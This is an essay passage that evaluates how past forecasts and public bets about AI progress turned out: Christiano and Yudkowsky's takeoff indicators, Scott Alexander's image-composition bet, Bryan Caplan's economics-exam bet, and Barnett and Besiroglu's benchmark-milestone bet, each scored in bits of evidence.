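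Christiano's projection for Codex reached at most $160 million in annual revenue by 2025, after four doublings. In late 2025, Anthropic announced that a single coding product, Claude Code, had reached annualized revenue of $1 billion about six months after its general release. Codex was OpenAI's product, but Christiano was using it to illustrate how such technology would grow, and his figure was much too low.

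Yudkowsky had offered to take "literally anything else", so he would have won that version of the bet. He also told Christiano that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as Codex, which was a good choice. But he had also said that five years of stagnation wouldn't surprise him much, so it is hard to know how much credit he should get. Neither man gave a probability, but if Yudkowsky had given revenue above $1 billion a 15% chance and Christiano had given it 5%, Yudkowsky would have scored 1.6 bits better than Christiano.

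High revenue also supports part of Christiano's wider forecast. In the same conversation, he and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI could earn large sums before anyone built a dangerous system. Christiano thought AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year fairly smoothly, as AI took over work that technology companies already paid for. Yudkowsky expected regulation to block most such gains, except in software.

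The main disagreement was about whether AI revenue would grow smoothly, and one product can't settle that. Claude Code's revenue jumped, but some of its customers had probably moved from other tools. A fair test would apply Christiano's later rule about fourfold jumps to the whole industry's revenue.

### Nvidia and TSMC

Christiano's forecast that Nvidia's shares would lag behind those of other AI companies went badly. Between September 2021 and the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times.

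Christiano had a better reason to be confident that Nvidia's markup would shrink, since he thought Google was catching up quickly with its own chips. But Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of what it sells, rose from about 65% in its 2022 financial year to about 75% in 2025. On average, it went from charging just under three times that cost to charging four times. Christiano never set a deadline, although Yudkowsky asked for one, so his prediction could still come true.

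The result counts against Christiano's assumption that competitors soon erode a leader's advantage. Yudkowsky had already called Nvidia's lead "pretty un-Paul-ish", but he made no forecast of his own, and Christiano warned him that he couldn't claim afterwards to have been right. Christiano's forecast therefore did worse than the stock market's, but Yudkowsky gets no credit for the result.

### Spending past $50 billion

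Whether the $50 billion threshold has been met now depends on which of Yudkowsky's two descriptions is used. He first spoke of spending on "particular AGI megaprojects" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI as capable as a person in all areas). In a conversation with Christiano and Cotra soon afterwards, he spoke of $50 billion "invested in a model".

Training a single model still seems to cost far less than the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 70 million hours to do 10²⁶. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, less than 1/300 of the threshold. This estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost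 of finding the method, but they would have to be huge to close the gap.

In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. If the buildings count as part of a project, Stargate seems close to what Yudkowsky meant by a megaproject, although the $500 billion is planned spending and the data centres will serve many models and customers.

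Yudkowsky said that an observer should "weakly" start to favour Christiano's view past $50 billion. If "weakly" means a likelihood ratio of 1.5, Christiano gains about 0.6 bits. The growth of the AI industry is somewhat stronger evidence for him. In a discussion with colleagues about what would count for each view, Christiano said that slow growth would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky, because he himself expected the industry to reach "absurd levels quite fast". It has since grown enormously. Yudkowsky's view was compatible with either slow or fast growth, so he should lose a little credit.

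### World output and the Riemann hypothesis

World output grew by roughly 3% a year from 2022 to 2025. A four-year doubling therefore can't have finished by the end of 2026, since output would have had to grow by more than 80% in 2026 alone. Output hadn't grown by even 10% in a single year by the end of 2025.

The absence of 10% growth is very weak evidence about takeoff. Christiano thought such growth was very likely before the end, but warned that it might come too late to be a useful test. If he had given it a 5% chance of happening by 2025 and Yudkowsky had given it 1%, its absence would be only 0.06 bits of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor.

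The two men had compared the dates of a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of faster growth, so the reported proof makes the ordinary growth more informative. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof while working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. The next day a group of independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step.

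Christiano had asked about an "automated proof", but here a mathematician, Alpöge, worked with the AI. In the news coverage, Williams put the mathematician in the title, while Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) mentioned only the AI. A strict judge could reasonably ask how much Alpöge contributed, but the result seems to fit Yudkowsky's looser version, that the hypothesis would be "machine-proven".

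If the proof counts, it came before sustained growth of 7%, an order Christiano had given a one in three chance. Yudkowsky had given a 40% to 65% chance of a proof before the end of the world. He didn't expect fast growth before then, so that range should be close to his chance that the proof would come before the growth. On that reading, the proof multiplies Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's by between 1.2 and 1.95, or about 0.3 to 1 bit.

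Even this is generous to Yudkowsky. Two days later Christiano said an early proof wouldn't surprise him much. If his considered probability was 50%, the result could favour either man slightly. Yudkowsky had also worried that the problem might be unusually easy for machine learning to attack while AGI was still far off. But he had hoped he could point to such a proof with a year or two to spare, and now he can.

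### Gradual automation of AI research

Christiano expected AI to speed up AI research gradually, starting well before it could do the whole job. At some point, people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people alone. He suggested that the pace might double again after another six months, and again three months after that. He was counting the field's overall output, as slowed by any delays that AI couldn't remove. When Yudkowsky asked whether slow human gatekeepers could hold everything up forever, Christiano said that in that case he would have been wrong.

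There is now good evidence that AI progress has sped up at one company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for an assessment published in November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

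In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) suspected that Mythos, a new and larger family of models, had caused a one-off jump, followed by a moderate acceleration as Anthropic used those models internally. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data in METR's chart well. On either reading, Anthropic's progress has sped up, though a factor of 1.63 would fall short of Christiano's doubling.

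Researchers' productivity may have risen more than overall progress. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. But research also needs computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, and doubling both doubles progress, then doubling only labour raises progress by about 40%.

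This sequence favours Christiano, who expected gradual automation, whereas Yudkowsky's view only allowed for it. When Christiano spoke of AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. Yudkowsky also thought a dangerous prototype could easily appear before companies had used earlier systems to automate much of their research. In February 2026 Kwa published a simple forecasting model in which AI automates 99% of AI research in about 2032, which would leave several more years of partial automation.

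One of two related events that Christiano said would count against him was a company automating itself on a giant scale without much effect on the outside economy. AI companies' large revenues are an effect on the outside economy, but they are hard to see in world economic growth.

The other indicator was an automated researcher that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. Christiano didn't expect this before a four-year doubling of world output, though he allowed for it near the start of one. Agents already do some work of this kind. A METR note from April 2026 sorted human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributing to a contest is easier than replacing a researcher, but if today's agents do meet Christiano's description, his forecast can be right only if a four-year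 doubling has already begun or is about to.

### Loss over time and loss at a given size

Christiano said that "any big break" in the trend relating model size to performance would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Cotra had just said she thought a break in that trend would be more telling than a break in a trend over time.

Suppose last year's model scored 1.00 on a test where lower is better, and this year's model is ten times as large and scores 0.90. If last year's methods would also have reached 0.90 at the new size, the trend from size to performance has held, and the larger size explains the improvement. If they would have reached only 0.97, something besides size also improved the score, and the trend has broken. A chart of scores against dates looks the same in both cases.

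In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published such a chart in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued for tracking AI progress by pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before later training turns it into an assistant. He gave the figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private set of OpenAI's code.

Cotra now works at METR and helped to analyse the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

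That is a dramatic break over time, but it doesn't show how well a model of a given size performs. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggested the fairly mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and used computing power it had been unable to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together, which fits that timing. gw didn't claim to know that this explanation was right, but thought METR should have treated it as the default.

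If gw is right, much of the drop came from making models larger again, which isn't the break Christiano had in mind. The two years of research could still have improved performance at a given size. But Christiano had said in 2021 that usefulness would rise smoothly, in steps whose size depended on when companies chose to release things. A company that saved up many small improvements for one model would produce a large step.

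Others credit better methods more. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) wrote that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. If better methods explain OpenAI's 2026 models, those models should have a lower loss than older methods would reach with the same computing power, and Yudkowsky could fairly claim a break. Knowing the size and training cost of each of the 13 models would largely settle this.

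### Big ideas or many small ones

The size of individual improvements matters too, because Christiano expected many small ones and Yudkowsky expected some big ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training method and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

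Christiano had said that a fourfold gain from a single idea would soon surprise him. In this experiment, all the changes of method over six years together produced slightly less than that. He had also predicted that the computing power needed for a given task would usually fall by less than half each year. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44 times over six years, or just under twofold a year, so this forecast holds too, though barely.

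The experiment supports Christiano, but it has large gaps. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about ten million times fewer than the limit Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and some ideas help only at larger scales. The experiment also covered only public methods and left out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

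Reinforcement learning is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and such a large improvement with almost no change in loss looks like the result of a clever idea. But Christiano had said that larger models might also need a change in what they learn to optimise, and reinforcement learning is such a change. It also needs a lot of additional computing power, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the idea.

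Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it tried. On the fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, a single straight line was the best fit. Epoch AI noted that companies had begun several changes within the same few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, which makes it difficult to credit the acceleration to any one of them.

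The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss doesn't show up in two broad capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one possible reason from METR researchers, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The researchers offered this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. For now, an observer could see either a sharp break or a steady trend, depending on whether they chose the loss curve or the indices.

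### The remaining signs

Most of the other events on the 2021 list haven't happened. Ordinary programmers don't earn $20 million a year, and Tesla isn't preparing a self-copying factory. Both would have favoured Christiano, but neither had a deadline, so their absence hardly counts against him.

One sign that would have favoured Yudkowsky was AI replacing programmers while investment in AI stayed small. This now looks very unlikely, because investment is not small. Another sign was a DeepMind demonstration worth ten times what it cost to develop, but judging this would require an agreed way to value research. DeepMind's protein-folding work might qualify if its value to science were counted, but not if only revenue were.

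Christiano considered a self-driving success by 2024 possible but unlikely for both Tesla and Waymo, and neither happened. Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, so Christiano can't gain credit against him for this.

### Later verdicts

Yudkowsky recorded two early judgements himself, both preserved by Christiano and Yudkowsky. On 19 October 2021 he called a new result an "iota of evidence" for Christiano, and two weeks later he made the much stronger claim that EfficientZero counted against him. Neither man appears to have published a full review of the list since then, although Yudkowsky had proposed reviewing it after three years.

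The people who analysed the 2026 data mostly wanted to know whether AI research had accelerated, but their disagreements also bear on which man was right. gw attributes the break in loss mostly to delayed but ordinary progress, which fits Christiano's view. METR's assessment of Anthropic describes AI speeding up its own development, which both men expected eventually. Christiano thought this would begin gradually and transform the economy along the way. So far, only the gradual start has clearly happened.

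A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, shared Yudkowsky's suspicion that people can always find a smooth trend afterwards, and concluded that Christiano's view was useless. The commenter added that steady work inside a company can look like a sudden leap to outsiders. OpenAI's loss data fit this second point well, since the public saw four years of internal measurements only in November 2026. The objection about finding trends afterwards has less force against the trend from model size to performance, because Christiano named that trend in advance as something that could count against him.

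## Three bets on image generation, university exams and benchmarks

Three bets from 2022 and early 2023 had deadlines and detailed written terms, unlike most of Christiano and Yudkowsky's indicators, which had no dates or probabilities. In all three, AI did better than the sceptical side had bet it would, sometimes years before the deadline. It is less clear how much of the underlying disagreements these results settled.

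### Five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator. It drew most of the things he asked for but combined them incorrectly. For example, a key meant for a raven's mouth might appear elsewhere in the image. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which roughly means combining parts correctly into a whole.

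Alexander guessed a slightly better language model would solve most of this, and expected the problem to go away with a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. Vitor believed the mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that language models had the same fault, but it was harder to see because they did well on vague requests, such as requests for poems. Truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete" to Vitor, or about as hard as building an AI with general human intelligence. Vitor offered to bet on it.

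Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would take the best image generator that either of them could get access to, with Alexander choosing which was best, and ask it for five pictures:

- A stained-glass picture of a woman in a library. On her shoulder is a raven, which has a key in its mouth.
- An oil painting of a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat.
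- Digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
- A 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
- Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball.

The generator would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts produced one or more pictures that were "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and Gwern would judge if they disagreed. (Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later evaluated the pictures, put the prize at $3,000, but the wording Alexander quotes says $100.)

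Allowing ten attempts made the test much easier than it looks. A generator that drew a scene correctly only once in 15 tries would have about a 50% chance of getting it right at least once in ten. If all five prompts were that hard for it, Alexander would also have had about a 50% chance of winning the bet.

### The early claim of victory

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. In his view, Google's image generator Imagen had drawn three of the five scenes. Google had announced Imagen in May, before he and Vitor made the bet. Most of the delay came from finding someone with access who would run his prompts. Another Google model, Parti, drew two scenes within ten attempts and a third on the eleventh.

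Imagen would not generate images of people, so Alexander had replaced the people in his prompts with robots. He accepted the robot farmer partly because it wore a little hat, and argued that the model would have drawn a human farmer equally well. Many of his readers disagreed. Edwin Chen of Surge AI asked his professional labellers to judge the pictures, and they passed only the one of the cat. Nothing on the llama's tail was clearly a bell. The robot didn't look much like a farmer, its surroundings didn't look much like a cathedral, and its basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

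| Date | Generator | Scenes correct, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 (Alexander) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 (a LessWrong reader), 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

Forecasters also had trouble with the grading. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. Its forecasters put the chance at 90%, while users of other prediction markets put it at 62%. Surge AI then tested two newer generators, and *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reported that neither had passed. DALL-E 3, the better of the two, got the cat and the farmer right. It put lipstick on a fox once, but the astronaut in that picture wasn't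 exactly holding the fox. Forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how fast the generators would improve, and their main mistake may have been in judging Chen's strictness.

The pictures from Imagen 3 led to another disagreement. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, using four attempts per prompt instead of ten. Alexander gave it three, because he thought the raven picture wasn't stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. Either score was enough to win, but this time he let the bet run to its deadline.

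On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and was willing to count the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. A generator that drew each scene correctly only half the time would get all five right on the first try about 3% of the time, so GPT-4o was probably much more reliable than the bet required. Alexander wrote that the judges now seemed right to have dismissed the earlier models, which had got some pictures right by coincidence. He also asked Vitor for the $100.

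### Whether the pictures tested understanding

Vitor had claimed that drawing such scenes required an internal model of the world, and that building one was about as hard as building general AI. The result counted against the second claim. Neither bettor gave a probability, but if Vitor had given a pass by 2025 a 10% chance and Alexander had given it 85%, Alexander would have gained about three bits from the result, far more than Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad.

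The first claim is much harder to test with pictures. GPT-4o may have drawn the scenes because it has some internal model of the world, in which case Vitor was right about what the task needed and wrong about how soon AI would have it. Or the task may never have needed such a model. Alexander thinks there is no fundamental difference between these explanations. In his view, an AI moves from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and people call it understanding once the patterns are as deep as those a human can match. For pictures to test the claim, Vitor would have had to say beforehand what a system without understanding could never draw, and the five prompts were the only answer the two had agreed on.

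The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has made his own bets on a list of harder tasks, accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet as written and that the field had made some progress. But he accused Alexander of proving a modest claim and then treating a much bolder one as proved, that AI had mastered compositionality. Marcus has a point about the wording, because Alexander's post begins by describing the bet as one on whether AI would "master image compositionality", a stronger claim than getting three scenes out of five right.

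But Alexander also published a prompt that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right. He asked for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a given headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth. He compared GPT-4o to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't hold it all in mind, although he admitted that he couldn't prove this and that the model has the prompt in front of it the whole time. Someone who agreed with Vitor could reply that a person can follow a prompt of any length by checking it piece by piece.

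A better test would have used new prompts with two relations between objects, then three, then four, and recorded the number of relations at which each generator began to fail. Vitor and Alexander could each have forecast that number. New prompts would also have removed the suspicion that the original five had influenced the generators' training. Nobody can now rule that out completely, because those prompts had been public and well known for three years before the final test.

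### Six economics exams

Alexander's readers argued over details such as the colour of a basketball. Bryan Caplan's bet on university exams was with Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI. Caplan would do the grading himself.

Tabarrok had assured Caplan that AI could already beat most of their economics students. In January 2023 Caplan tested this claim by giving ChatGPT the midterm from his autumn labour economics course. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) wrote that enthusiasm for AI looked to him more like mass hysteria than a sensible reaction. He argued from base rates, estimating that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised.

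Barnett was surprised that Caplan found a D disappointing. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, pointed out that ten years earlier an AI usually couldn't write even a coherent answer to an economics question. He was looking at how fast the grade had improved, while Caplan was looking at the grade. Barnett offered a bet, and Caplan, who by then had won 24 in a row, accepted these terms:

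- By 30 January 2029 Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. It may take each exam only once.
- Caplan will grade the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six. Otherwise Caplan wins $500.
- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist they both accept. The economist can throw out that exam and replace it with the one before it. If they exclude more than four exams, the bet is off.

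Barnett paid his $500 upfront, much as Caplan (2017) had paid Yudkowsky in a bet on the end of the world. The terms were meant to compensate Barnett for expected inflation.

Caplan has an obvious conflict of interest in grading the exam, and he could also write questions that he knew were hard for AI. The right of appeal limits both problems. Tabarrok, the first person named to hear appeals, already had a higher opinion of AI's economics than Caplan did, which helps Barnett.

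### GPT-4 takes the midterm

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and one of Caplan's readers, Collin Gray, ran the same exam through it. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave its answers 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. Only three of his students had done better. Barnett ran the exam through GPT-4 separately and gave the answers he got 66. He was trying to copy Caplan's strict marking but had never taught economics.

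GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what particular economists had written. Such questions suit a model trained on an enormous amount of text. Without them, it still scored 53 out of 80, or 66%. It did worst on a question about a government that starts licensing car mechanics without improving their work. Caplan's answer key said wages will definitely rise, because licensing reduces the supply of mechanics. GPT-4 answered that a rise wasn't guaranteed and got 3 out of 10. A reader of Barnett's post thought GPT-4's answer was reasonable, since a licence that is easy to get might not keep any mechanics out.

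Caplan wrote that he had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If that even mix meant a 50% chance of an A on each exam, independently, the AI would get at least five As out of six about 11% of the time, so Caplan would have put his chance of winning at about 89%. After seeing the result, he put it at 10% to 15%. By the same calculation, that corresponds to an AI with about a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

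Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his blog post with the answers during training, but knowledgeable friends assured him that it hadn't. He then gave it the first midterm from a new course. At the beginning of April, Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, and called it "the real deal". A score of 50 was enough for an A.

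This is much better evidence than the first exam because no old versions of the new exam existed. But the marking of one question was open to dispute. It asked whether an effective altruist, someone who tries to do the most good with each dollar, should fund an experiment with a universal basic income. Caplan took marks off partly because GPT-4's answer didn't mention that the point of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. A reader objected that he was penalising the model for an answer that conflicted with his politics. Any such bias would have lowered GPT-4's mark, and it still got an A.

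Caplan admitted that he had been wrong to rely on base rates and that AI was the exception. Raising someone's estimate that a technology will deliver from 5% to more than 50% takes evidence that is over 19 times as likely if the technology delivers as if it doesn't, which is more than four bits. Two exam results alone seem too little for that, since an AI could excel at exams and still disappoint its buyers. One of his readers pointed out that the rule itself was the bigger problem. On Caplan's figures, someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right at least 95% of the time but wrong about every important technology.

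Caplan didn't concede the bet. He thought he might still win by luck, and he noted that high inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay, which gave him a small financial reason to wait. He doesn't appear to have formally conceded since, and the deadline is more than two years away. Manifold also showed traders on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* a related question about the exam bet, where the price implied a 7% chance that Caplan would win.

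### Seven milestones

Nine months before he bet Caplan that AI would progress quickly, Barnett had taken the opposite position in another bet. In April 2022 a LessWrong post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to pull a "fire alarm". Barnett and a fellow researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, thought the claim was strongly overstated and worried that it would lead to hasty decisions.

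Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one of them would happen by a given date. They offered even odds for 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030 they would risk $1 to win $3.

| Milestone | What the rules required | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in many subjects | An average above 80% on every test | The trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years |
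| A huge training run | More than 10³⁰ operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion from cloud companies, for one model | Computing was doubling every six months, which would easily be enough |
| MATH | More than 90%, without a calculator or running code | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | More than 80% of competition-level problems solved with the first program submitted | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
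| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano's criteria, with no need to release the model | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away | Less than 1% errors, in under 120% of the time a person takes | Probably still right to doubt this one |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, by Tesla's own figures | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

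They took two bets. A user called Tomás B. put $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger put $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version.

Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if any two milestones happened, so they needed nearly all of them to be unlikely. If the seven were independent and each had a 23% chance of happening by 2026, two or more would happen about half the time. For 2030, they would break even if each had about a 34% chance. The milestones weren't independent, because a better language model would help with several at once. This made it more likely both that none would happen and that several would, and it raises the break-even figures somewhat.

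### Why few people took the bet

Readers complained that Barnett's offer didn't contradict the post he was answering. Someone could think there was a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI by 2029 and a 60% chance of two milestones by 2030, and rightly decline a bet that was worth taking only if the milestones were more than 75% likely. Barnett replied that he had also offered even odds on 2026. He wrote that he would have been baffled if anyone thought AGI was imminent while AI still couldn't drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematics word problems.

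Some readers thought an AI could be dangerous without being good at physical tasks. One said an AGI could become dictator of every country while still being unable to wash dishes. The original poster, who had by then retracted the post, imagined an AI that was superb at writing software but understood the physical world only slightly better than existing systems did. For someone with that view, the robot and the car were weak evidence of how close the danger was.

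The return was also unattractive. Helm-Burger had to tie up $1,500 for almost eight years to gain $500, which comes to less than 4% a year. People who expected AI to kill them or make money irrelevant had even less reason to accept. Barnett and Besiroglu offered a series of two-year contracts to make the wait less of a problem.

The odds are a limited guide to Barnett's own views. Soon after taking the bets, he said he thought he would probably lose the 2030 one, which could still be a good bet at 3 to 1. He had chosen benchmarks because he thought people on both sides of the takeoff debate expected high scores before AGI, whatever they expected to happen to the economy. That made the terms acceptable to more people, but it also meant that, as with the Olympiad, the outcome would be nearly useless for telling slow takeoff from fast.

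### Barnett's retrospective and the settlement

Barnett's confidence began to fall within three months, when Google's model Minerva scored more than 50% on MATH. The previous best had been 6.9%. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of the benchmark and on examples picked out by bloggers. When he downloaded the problems, he found that many needed only a formula and some arithmetic. The old record was set by a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model, so it made the benchmark look much harder than it was. He lowered his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. By November he thought he would probably lose.

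In a later retrospective he went through the milestones and found poor reasoning behind almost every one. He wrote that making the bet had been a bad idea even for someone with medium or long timelines. The training-run milestone is the clearest example of the poor reasoning. If the computing used for training doubles every six months, it grows 128-fold in three and a half years. At constant prices, a company's spending on a training run would rise from about $8 million to $1 billion in that time. He wrote in a comment on Manifold that he hadn't realised that extrapolating past trends meant he and Besiroglu would lose unless progress slowed a lot.

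Other people made reasonable forecasts for some of the same benchmarks. *AI forecasting two years in* compares the results with predictions made by the summer of 2022. The MATH score was at the 41st percentile of the forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. Forecasters who knew about Minerva had an advantage over Barnett in April, but he could have read the MATH problems and calculated the growth in computing before he made the offer.

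Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It wasn't clear that even two milestones had been met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the rules required more than 80% on each of its 57 tests, and Barnett doubted that it had done this. Readers were already telling him he had lost, and he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. Both men paid, and Helm-Burger accepted the early payment but wanted the option of returning it if progress turned out unexpectedly slow.

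He has no reason to return it. By the 2026 deadline, AI had won gold at the Olympiad under the bet's criteria, and models had scored above 90% on MATH. AI had not met the dishwashing and driving milestones. The losing side could have disputed the MATH result, because the rules excluded models that had trained on the test problems. One reader cited research suggesting that this had happened. Another replied that changing the numbers in a problem, as the researchers had done, can make it harder for people too. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded, so the dispute did not have to be settled.

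Barnett was also surprised that so few people had bet against him. A reader wondered whether many of those who talked about short timelines didn't believe in them. Barnett thought they just hadn't looked at the benchmarks closely enough to see how easy they were, a mistake he had also made.

Besiroglu has since bet on the other side. In March 2025, when he was already a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet him that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 on its own and at a cost comparable to human experts. Litt gave 3 to 1 odds, so he needed to be at least 75% sure of winning, and Besiroglu only 25%. Like Caplan, Litt judges the work himself. According to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he now expects to lose.

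### How close each test came to the dispute

| | Five pictures | Six exams | Seven milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the two sides disagreed about | Whether image generators lack understanding | Whether AI is mostly hype | Whether extremely dangerous AI could be a few years away |
| Source of the tasks | Written for the bet and public from the start | Caplan's latest exams | Four tests of AI systems, the size or cost of a training run, one robot and one car |
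| Who decides | The bettors, then Gwern | Caplan, then Tabarrok or another economist | Mostly public documents |

The third bet in the table tested its underlying dispute least directly. A reader argued that because Barnett had lost so early, he should accept that extremely dangerous AI might arrive between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed. He said that over about two years, his median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from around 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought regulation, war or other setbacks could cause long delays between the two, though he considered the mid-2030s the single most likely time for the transformation.

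This was a fair answer. Suppose someone who expected transformation by 2029 gave two milestones a 95% chance of being reached by 2026, and someone who expected it in 2047 but had checked the trends gave them 80%. Reaching the milestones would favor the first forecast over the second by only a quarter of a bit. If Barnett had given them 45%, it would favor the first forecast over his by slightly more than one bit. Most of his loss therefore came from not checking the trends. Caplan had made the same distinction on Econlib in 2017, when he wrote that someone who gives 1,000 to 1 odds and loses may only have been foolish to offer such odds.

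The pictures were much closer to what Vitor and Alexander disagreed about, because Vitor had pointed to this kind of failure as the central problem. But testing for it meant judging each picture by eye, and in 2022 two sets of judges disagreed about whether Alexander had won. The milestones relied on published scores, which are easy to check, but Barnett and Besiroglu had chosen some scores without knowing what those scores measured.

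The exams fell somewhere in between. Caplan could set new ones every term, so an AI couldn't just memorise the answers, and a grade for written explanations is harder to earn by guessing than a multiple-choice score. But exam grades are a weak proxy for economic value. One of Caplan's readers said they would have been far more willing to bet on something people pay for, such as marketing copy or television scripts. Another doubted that exam results had much to do with doing a job. The exams still changed Caplan's mind, largely because he had a definite expectation of when an AI would reach the grades, and GPT-4 reached them years earlier.

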